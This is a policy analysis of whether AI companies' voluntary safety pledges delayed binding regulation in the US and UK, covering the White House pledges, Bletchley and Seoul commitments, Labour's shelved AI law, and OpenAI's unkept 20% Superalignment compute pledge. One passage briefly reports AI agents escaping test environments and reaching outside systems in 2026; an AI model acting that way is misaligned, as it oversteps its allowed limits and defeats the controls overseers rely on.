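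Officials also had a reason to want pledges whether or not they believed them. Buchanan recalled that Biden and his staff thought they could not move at "typical government speed" on AI. A pledge could take effect at once, while the order needed months of meetings. The Washington Times (2023) described the same motive less flatteringly, reporting that the administration wanted people to see it acting while officials and Congress debated rules.

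Some evidence supports a narrower claim, that the White House wrote a weaker order because the companies had already promised to behave well. *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, an August 2023 Fortune interview with Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, described the American approach as relying partly on the cooperation of large technology firms. Buchanan thought the pledges had worked. He said in 2024 that each major release since the pledges had come with a long report on testing, and that the companies had made real progress on watermarking. He also said that the order "built on" the pledges. Officials who were satisfied with voluntary testing might well have settled for requiring companies to report the results.

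Buchanan, however, gave a different reason, saying he did not want the government to limit AI's potential unduly. At an event in December 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he described the administration's approach as a "light touch" and argued that safety standards help a technology to advance, as they had helped the railways. He also said there had been "no AI regulation", which is hard to reconcile with a mandatory reporting rule. He was speaking six weeks before Trump took office and hoped the new administration would keep some of the work, so he had a reason to make it sound uncontroversial. Still, he could have held these views about the drawbacks of regulation without trusting any company. When the Washington AI Network's interviewer asked whether the companies were telling him everything, he replied, "I'm sure no company is telling the government everything."

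Biden does not seem to have been reassured either. Reed called him "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), which also reported that a 30-minute meeting to review the final order ran to 70 minutes. It is also not clear that a tougher order would have been unpopular. Keegan (2023) noted in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* that surveys showed most Americans favoured regulating AI and that some executives had "practically begged" for it.

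Some critics trace the administration's ideas to the people it hired. Buchanan had been a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that the centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Any influence this had on the order would have come through the officials' own beliefs about AI and would not have required promises from executives.

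The pledges probably did not lead the White House to put off binding rules. They may have led it to ask for less, but the limits of presidential power and a general reluctance to restrict AI explain the order's modest reach at least as well. Records showing that officials had drafted stricter terms before July 2023 and dropped them once the companies signed would change this judgement.

### Congress and later rules

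The pledges could also have delayed binding rules indirectly, by making a law seem less urgent to Congress. But Schumer responded by promising to build on them, and Blumenthal and Hawley still published their framework that September. The industry did not publicly claim that the pledges were enough. Microsoft repeated its support for licensing highly capable models on the day of the announcement. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023) reported that the software trade group BSA, to which Microsoft belongs, said it looked forward to working with Congress on legislation.

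The day after signing the order, Biden invited the four senators leading on AI to the Oval Office. Buchanan, who was there, found the meeting unusually bipartisan. By the following June Congress had passed very little, and Buchanan blamed funding for Ukraine, the fight over who would be Speaker, the effort to keep the government open and the approaching election. His list doesn't rule out the pledges as a cause, because he had no reason to blame his own administration's pledges. But the other demands on Congress would have slowed an AI bill even if the seven companies had made no pledges.

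The pledges had a clearer effect on what later rules contained. The order turned voluntary safety testing into a duty to report test results. The United States and its G7 allies released a code of conduct for AI developers on the same day as the order. Buchanan said the code, which was also voluntary, drew "heavily" on the pledges. Starting from terms that the leading companies had already accepted made quick agreement easier, but those terms did not include outside approval before a release. Neither the order nor the code added it, although Altman had recommended it to the Senate in May.

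## Why did UK ministers choose not to legislate for advanced AI?

A British government with a Commons majority can usually pass the laws it wants, so the kind of gridlock that slowed AI bills in Congress cannot explain why the United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Three governments have had the choice since 2023. Rishi Sunak's said it was too early to legislate, Keir Starmer's promised a law and never introduced it, and Andy Burnham's says a law could lose the country access to the best models. Company promises probably had some influence on the first decision, in early 2024, but there is little sign that they influenced the later ones.

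### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 Sunak's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of planned policy). It set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and ways for people to contest decisions and get redress. It proposed no new AI law or regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, competition and data protection, would apply the principles in their own fields. Ministers expected to give those regulators a legal duty to take account of the principles later, but that duty would not have bound AI companies.

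The white paper argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make the government slower to respond to changes in the technology. It also said that it was too early to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

Eight weeks later, on 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed the dangers of AI, including threats to human existence, and voluntary steps that the companies were considering. The government had already published its policy, so nothing the three men said that day can have caused it. Ministers had outlined the same approach in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies may have reassured officials privately before then, but the reasons ministers gave were about the drawbacks of regulation and did not depend on trusting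 the companies.

The meeting could still have affected whether ministers kept to the policy once they began to take the dangers more seriously. In June Sunak announced that the three companies would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. The government built much of its later policy on this specific assurance.

Under the white paper's approach, a medicines regulator could act on an AI system that a hospital used, but no existing regulator was responsible for the company that built the underlying model. Parliament was still discussing this gap three years later. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates the regulators. It also finds that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems,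 even though those businesses are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm.

### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley agreement

In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. But he also said the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", because they were competing to build the best models quickly and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He announced a public body to test the models, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI).

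Sunak was openly sceptical of companies' claims that their models were safe, but his plan depended on their promise to let the government check. AISI had no legal power to demand access to a model, so it could test only those that developers chose to provide.

The companies made that promise more formally a week later, at the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. Ten governments, the European Union and leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan that was not legally binding, under which governments would help test new models before and after release. Sunak presented it as the end of a period in which companies alone had tested their models.

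In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government set out when binding rules would be needed. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once people understood the risks better. Until then, ministers would consider a law only if they were not sufficiently confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They also wanted to be sure that a law would not unduly harm innovation or competition.

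Ministers had said in advance that their confidence in voluntary measures was one reason they were not legislating, which is the strongest evidence of reliance in the British case. The White House, by contrast, had presented its pledges as a first step towards binding rules that it was already preparing. But loss of confidence was only one of several conditions for a UK law, so the document does not show that ministers would have legislated if the companies had promised nothing.

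Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving AISI access, and that Anthropic had released its latest models in March without letting AISI test them first. Google DeepMind had allowed some testing before full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate body in every country.

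The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) addressed the reports in May. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and said the next government should be ready to legislate if voluntary methods fell short. By then Sunak had called a general election, which he lost in July. His government had only a few weeks to act on the reports, so its inaction is weak evidence of whether it would have carried out its February policy. Access also improved when Anthropic gave AISI a model to test before release in June and OpenAI did the same later in the year.

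### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The day before Sunak called the election, the UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, which 16 companies had signed. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release, and to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate". Each would publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It would not develop or release a model if it could not do so. The companies also promised to be open about how they were keeping these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

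Google signed, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a safety report. The model came out on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version that anyone could use. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a six-page model card followed three weeks later, and that one expert on AI governance called it "meager". A longer report appeared in late June, three months after the public release.

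At the start of July a parliamentarian asked the technology department what assessment it had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied within a week. In her answer, *Google* (Clark, 2025), she said the government expects all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI is in discussions with every major developer. She welcomed a new safety framework from Google but did not say whether the company had complied, or whether anyone in government had tried to find out.

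On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, from more than ten parties and all four of the UK's legislatures. One of them is George Freeman, a Conservative MP who, when the white paper came out, was science minister in the department responsible for it. The signatories demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say which outside bodies had tested each model and exactly when.

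Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that outside testers, including AISI, examined its models for safety during development, and that they had done so for Gemini 2.5. Google had earlier refused to tell journalists whether AISI had taken part. The statement gave no dates, so it was unclear whether AISI had tested the model before 25 March or after the public had access to it.

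Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. Nobody showed that it had failed to test the model before release, and the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing results. Under the passage the letter relied on, companies are to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing risk, which a company could claim to satisfy with a general description of its methods. The letter's complaint about openness is stronger. Millions of people could use a frontier model for weeks before they could read anything about its safety tests, and calling the model experimental did not change what they could do with it. Nolan notes that Meta and OpenAI, which were also signatories, drew similar criticism that spring.

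The government's reaction matters more to the question of reliance than Google's wording. An official who holds back a law because of a promise has a strong reason to check whether the company keeps it. Clark could easily have reported the result of such a check, but she did not. Perhaps her department thought the longer report, published just before the question, had settled the matter. Ministers may also have been reluctant to criticise a company whose cooperation AISI needed. Either way, a government whose decision on legislation depended on companies keeping these promises would probably have answered differently.

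### Labour's promised law

Labour took office in July 2024 with a plan to replace voluntary promises with law. That February, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that a Labour government would make companies share their test results. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. But the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme for Parliament, included no AI bill and said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation.

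In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate the following year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the government had delayed the bill. The paper's Labour sources said ministers wanted to align with President Trump's new administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In the same month the UK joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. By June Kyle was planning a larger bill, also covering copyright, for the next session of Parliament.

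The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* stated in November 2026 that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

None of the reported reasons for the delay involved new confidence in the companies. Labour had looked at the same voluntary agreements as the Conservatives and concluded that they should be law, and the companies made no notable new promise between the election and the delay. The government in Washington, however, had changed. Under the four-step test, Labour passed up a binding rule that was plainly a realistic option, but the companies' assurances do not seem to have been the reason.

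### Pressure to legislate in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and reached outside systems. AISI also had an incident. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, to ask whether the government still believed that voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

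Three days later, Narayan updated Parliament in a statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), that does not mention the voluntary commitments. He said that existing good practice in security, together with thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. On that view, better guidance would seem a natural response, and Narayan promised to consider changes to the government's cyber-security standards. But the companies involved were among the most expert in the world and had not followed existing good practice, which is an argument for requiring it.

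By October he was more direct about the companies, telling MPs in a second statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. Three years after Bletchley, ministers still had to negotiate to keep AISI's access to models before release, and he disclosed that they had spent the previous few weeks in talks with the companies and the US government. The talks had succeeded, and AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including a version of Google's Gemini 4.

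The business committee opened its inquiry the next day. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and the committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026).

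*Guardrails for growth*, the report that followed on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no independent verification of what companies say about safety, no legal power to obtain a model, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. If AISI found a serious danger and the company disagreed, the decision would rest with the company.

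The committee's Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members recommend a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They also concede, as ministers often point out, that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models outside the reach of British law.

### The clause in the cyber bill

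The government did propose one set of binding powers. On 19 October it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is intended to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed rules will follow after consultation with industry.

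Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause went much further, letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith also objects that the government introduced these broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament almost no time to examine them.

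The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If the powers become law in the form Smith describes, some frontier developers will face binding regulation in Britain for the first time, even though ministers say they oppose an AI law. The rules would apply to a developer because of who uses its model, so they might not cover a powerful model that is still in development or that no essential service has adopted.

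### Ministers' reasons for not passing an AI law

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected an AI law on the same BBC programme where Kyle had promised one almost three years earlier. He said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main worry was a situation in which Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said that no country could pass such a law alone, because much of the race was between the United States and China.

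The loss Reynolds described would affect British businesses and public services, which use American models. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials also had a narrower fear that AISI might lose its early access to American systems if the government created a new regulator. A threat to withdraw early access is easier to believe than a threat to leave the British market, because companies would lose money by leaving but earn nothing directly from letting AISI test a model early and could stop with little loss.

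Some evidence bears on the first. Smith, who shares Reynolds's concern, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The EU has a binding AI Act and the UK has no equivalent, yet the rates differ by only four percentage points. Unless the delayed releases include the models that matter most, this suggests a law would cause some delays but would not cut Britain off from new models. A British law might still be riskier than a European one, because the UK is a much smaller market and companies would give up less by avoiding it.

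Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, answered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries regulate most imported products this way, including cars and medicines. Such a law would not cover a model that a company in California used only internally, or one whose weights anyone could download, so Reynolds is right that a national law would leave serious risks in place. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports Reynolds saying that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law. But few supporters of a law claim that it would remove every risk, and the committee had asked for an international agreement as well as a statute.

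Narayan has offered other reasons. At Labour's conference in the autumn, he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) also quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also does not address the safety of models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

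Narayan's better argument is that a law achieves little unless the state can enforce it. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had little effect until the government created an inspectorate in 1833. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said that he would not look to law alone. AISI's staff of more than 100 technical specialists gives Britain more expertise than most governments have. But AISI has no right of entry, whereas Parliament created the factory inspectors by statute and allowed them to enter a mill without its owner's consent.

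The prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded more worried than either of them. On 30 November he read a committee of senior MPs a letter from AISI, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. One of the four principles Burnham set out was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers were managing risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him that "intervention is needed". He described the principles as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, which he would pursue when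 Britain took over the presidency of the G20.

### Belief in the companies or fear of losing them

If executives were telling the prime minister in November 2026 that someone should intervene, their assurances can hardly explain why the government would not pass a law. By then ministers were also saying in public that they could not depend on companies to judge their own risks. Reynolds's argument depends only on the companies' power to withhold their products, so it works just as well for someone who believes nothing they say about safety.

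Sunak's government is harder to judge. It was sceptical of companies' safety claims but accepted their promises of access, and it named confidence in voluntary measures as a reason to wait. Its decision in February 2024 meets the first three conditions of the test, since the Bletchley promises were identifiable and ministers knew of them and had the votes to legislate. The fourth is doubtful, because the government would probably have waited without the promises. It had chosen to avoid new law before it received any, arguing that the technology was poorly understood and that early rules could harm innovation, and it gave the same reasons afterwards. The promises may have made waiting easier to defend, and without them Sunak would have had no quick way to get AISI any models to test. Cabinet papers or drafts of the February document could show whether officials seriously considered a statutory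 duty to provide access and dropped it because the companies had agreed to cooperate.

Personal ties between the government and the industry are another possible explanation. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit and later advised Starmer on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while he still chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in her September letter. The appointment came long after the decisions of 2023 and 2024 and is not evidence that he acted for any company when he advised on them. It does show that the government and the companies draw their experts from the same small group of people.

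The current policy still involves one form of reliance. Ministers who hold back legislation in order to protect AISI's early access are relying on companies to keep providing it, which the companies have no legal duty to do. If a company withdrew that access anyway, ministers would lose one of their reasons for not requiring it by law.

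## What did US legislators ask OpenAI in 2024, and what did they learn?

In the summer of 2024, eight members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters asking whether it was keeping its safety promises. OpenAI answered the first in nine days and restated its best-known promise in looser terms. Legislators learned more that September, when two people who had left the company testified under oath. The episode helped produce a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which had not become law by August 2026.

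### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before seven companies made their pledges at the White House, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a researcher. In the announcement, quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips.

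This promise was harder to keep than most because safety researchers need the same chips as product teams, and any chip they use cannot help with the next release. OpenAI's own records could also show whether the company had kept it.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024 that the company had never kept that promise. Kahn spoke to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. All said that the team received far less than 20% in the company's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman with Sutskever's vote and then reinstated him. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for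 AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the share at 1% to 2%.

The pledge was loosely worded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The 20% also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company had 100 units then and 1,000 units four years later, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. Because the four years run until July 2027, OpenAI could argue that it has not yet broken the pledge, even though it disbanded the team after ten months.

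### Resignations, exit agreements and rushed tests

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing over theories about how to make future ones safe. That view of safety research is defensible, but OpenAI had based the pledge on a different one. By late August, nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

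The departures also drew attention to the exit agreements OpenAI made people sign. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox published the terms in May, Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing its paperwork.

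On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* (Tom's Guide) reports their central claim that AI companies have important information about what their systems can do and cannot be relied on to share it voluntarily. They also pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

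The Washington Post published two further reports in July. In the first, employees said that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. In the second, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting concerns to the authorities. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) argues that the rushed tests undermined OpenAI's pledge to the White House. The tests certainly went against the pledge's purpose, but they could still have met its wording, because the companies had promised only to red-team their models, without saying for how long.

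### Three letters to Sam Altman

On 22 July 2024, five senators sent Altman 12 questions and requested answers by 13 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, led the group, which included Ben Ray Luján, Mark Warner, Angus King and Peter Welch. Welch had questioned Altman at the May 2023 hearing.

The senators first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its promise to use 20% of its computing resources for AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what share it was using. They also asked about employment agreements, ways for staff to raise concerns, protection against theft, testing by independent experts and the monitoring of models after release. They asked OpenAI to commit to letting government agencies test its next major model before release. Finally, they requested documents showing how the company planned to meet its White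 House commitments. No public body checked those commitments, so the senators had to ask the company itself for evidence.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, was interested in a narrower assurance, OpenAI's statement that it had fixed its agreements. His staff had asked the company for records on 19 and 29 July. On 1 August Grassley (2024) put three questions to Altman, with a deadline of 15 August:

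1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms, and could it provide the new versions?
2. How many times since the start of 2023 had employees asked for permission to give information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed it?
3. How many SEC investigations had the company faced, and how had they ended?

The second question could help test the whistleblowers' allegation that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to the government. If OpenAI reported even one request for consent, that would support the allegation. A count of zero would be harder to interpret, since employees might have had nothing to report or might have been afraid to ask.

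Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to OpenAI on 8 August and asked for a reply within two weeks. Warren and Trahan (2024) compared Altman's public statements with what the company had reportedly done. In written testimony for the May 2023 hearing, he had called it "vital" that AI companies follow safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release. Yet in 2022 Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Warren and Trahan also cited the rushed tests of GPT-4o and the former OpenAI board's statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

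Warren and Trahan asked for a full list of every time a product had bypassed safety checks, and for a chart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked about Altman's private investments, reportedly worth at least $2.8 billion. His stake in Reddit rose in value by $69 million when OpenAI agreed to train its models on the site's content. Warren and Trahan thought deals like this could give him a personal reason to release products quickly. They said they wanted the information to decide whether Congress needed to act.

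### What OpenAI told the senators

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the five senators on 31 July. NDTV published a news agency's summary of his reply, and Warren and Trahan quoted parts of the reply in their own letter. The exchange on six of the twelve questions went as follows.

| Senators' question | Kwon's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI honour the 20% pledge, and how? | Yes, over a period of several years and across all its safety work | Partly answered |
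| Will it stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other | Answered, with an exception |
| Will it remove other penalties, such as barring critics from selling their shares? | It had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so | Avoided |
| Can staff raise safety concerns, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | It had opened an anonymous hotline in March 2024 | First part answered, second avoided |
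| Does it have a policy against retaliation? | Its staff handbook bans retaliation and allows reports to any government agency | Answered |
| Will it commit to government testing of its next model? | It was moving towards an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute | Partly answered |

The question about selling shares mattered because OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell on a stock exchange and depended on sales that the company organised. A former employee excluded from those sales might own valuable shares but be unable to sell them. Kwon's assurance that former employees would keep their shares did not address this problem.

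Kwon also changed the 20% pledge. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent AI, but Kwon described it as a commitment to "AI safety" in general and wrote that the company had always meant it to cover safety work by every team. OpenAI did say in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives his claim some support, but all of those teams were supposed to be working on superintelligence. Under the new description, OpenAI could count ordinary work on its current products, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

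The period also changed, from four years to a "multi-year period" with no end date, so there was no point at which anyone could say OpenAI had missed its target. The base was still the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In their question, the senators had loosely described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources for AI safety research. Leaving out the fixed base made the pledge sound larger than it was, and the description also omitted the focus on superintelligence. The news agency's summary repeated the loose version, so a reader could easily have thought that OpenAI was setting aside a fifth of all its chips.

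OpenAI had started changing its exit agreements before any of the letters arrived. In May 2024, after the Vox report, it told current and former employees that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms, and in July it sent a further notice and updated the documents. The press probably did more than Congress to bring this about, although growing interest in Washington may have contributed to the July changes. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, told the Washington Post that besides changing its paperwork, OpenAI had to undo the message it had sent its staff about speaking up.

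### The limits of a letter

A congressional committee can force a company to answer questions by issuing a subpoena, but an individual member cannot. None of the three letters came with a subpoena or mentioned a penalty for refusing, so their deadlines were requests. Grassley signed his letter as the senior Republican on the Budget Committee while Democrats controlled the Senate, so he could not have issued a subpoena alone.

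Such letters can still be useful, because they get a company to commit itself in writing. After 31 July the senators had a signed and dated statement of what OpenAI said its policies were. Within eight days, Warren and Trahan used it to ask more specific questions. Kwon had mentioned a hotline, so they asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. He had also mentioned early access for the US AI Safety Institute, so they asked whether the institute could delay or stop a release.

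A letter cannot show whether the company's statements are true. When the senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its pledge, the company could most easily answer with another promise. Records of how many chips it had given to safety research would have settled the matter, but only OpenAI had them. Grassley, Warren and Trahan asked for documents and numbers, which would have been much better evidence, but OpenAI had no legal duty to provide them.

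Unanswered questions are also hard to interpret. Kwon's failure to address share sales does not prove that OpenAI was using them to keep people quiet, and the company may have wanted to keep its options open. Legislators still had this problem two years later, when Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI's reply to a letter about its 2026 security incidents was "silent" on two of his questions.

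Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety laws, welcomed the senators' letter but called it insufficient. In the Center for AI Policy's *US Senators Demand AI Safety Disclosure From OpenAI* (2024), he said that without legislation the public was relying mainly on voluntary commitments, which companies had not always honoured.

### Insiders under oath

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee, which had heard from Altman the year before, took sworn testimony from four people who had worked inside AI companies. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and William Saunders was a safety researcher there until February 2024. The other two were Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

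Blumenthal began by recalling that Altman had once sat in his office and "assured me that there were going to be safeguards", according to the transcript in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024). Altman had mentioned red teams and other protections, much as he did when he spoke publicly to the subcommittee. Blumenthal had been convinced in 2023 that Altman cared about the risks, but he now said that the lesson of social media was "don't trust big tech", and that companies were cutting corners.

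At the hearing, Hawley read Toner what Altman had testified in 2023 about OpenAI's testing and audits before each release, and asked if it was accurate. Toner replied that the company's activities could accurately be described that way. She said the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. A company could truthfully say it had tested a product whether it brought in its safety team when it first designed the product or handed the team a nearly finished version a couple of weeks before launch.

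Toner's answer explains why the senators had learned so little from Altman's assurance. He had described OpenAI's practices but had not said how long its tests lasted or whether a bad result could stop a launch. Toner also gave an example of a safeguard failing. She said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board that the two companies had set up to approve such releases.

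Saunders gave the most serious new evidence when he testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 to protect its unreleased models from disloyal staff. Saunders did not say whether the weaknesses lasted beyond that date, so his testimony does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. He confirmed under oath that the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He also said that OpenAI often chose a release date first and then decided how much safety work would fit.

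Neither witness had seen the GPT-4o tests first-hand, because Toner had left the board and Saunders had left the company before they took place. Toner had also voted to dismiss Altman, and no one from OpenAI was there to respond. But her testimony did not seem vindictive. She agreed that Altman's description could be accurate, praised some of OpenAI's later safety plans and said that her level of concern depended on how fast the technology advanced.

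*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) recommended that Congress require outside audits of some AI systems and license the auditors. Without independent audits, Toner wrote, lawmakers are "forced to rely on companies' own representations" about what they are doing and why it is safe. An auditor could also examine confidential information that a company would not want to publish. Harris criticized voluntary promises more broadly. He said there had been very little clear progress on the White House commitments, and that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one takes its customers.

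By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had followed through on one of the assurances in Kwon's letter. Senator Alex Padilla noted that the company and Anthropic had agreed to share their models with the US AI Safety Institute before and after release. Toner welcomed the agreement but had not seen its terms. She expected most of the testing to take place in private, so Congress would have to ask the institute how well it was working.

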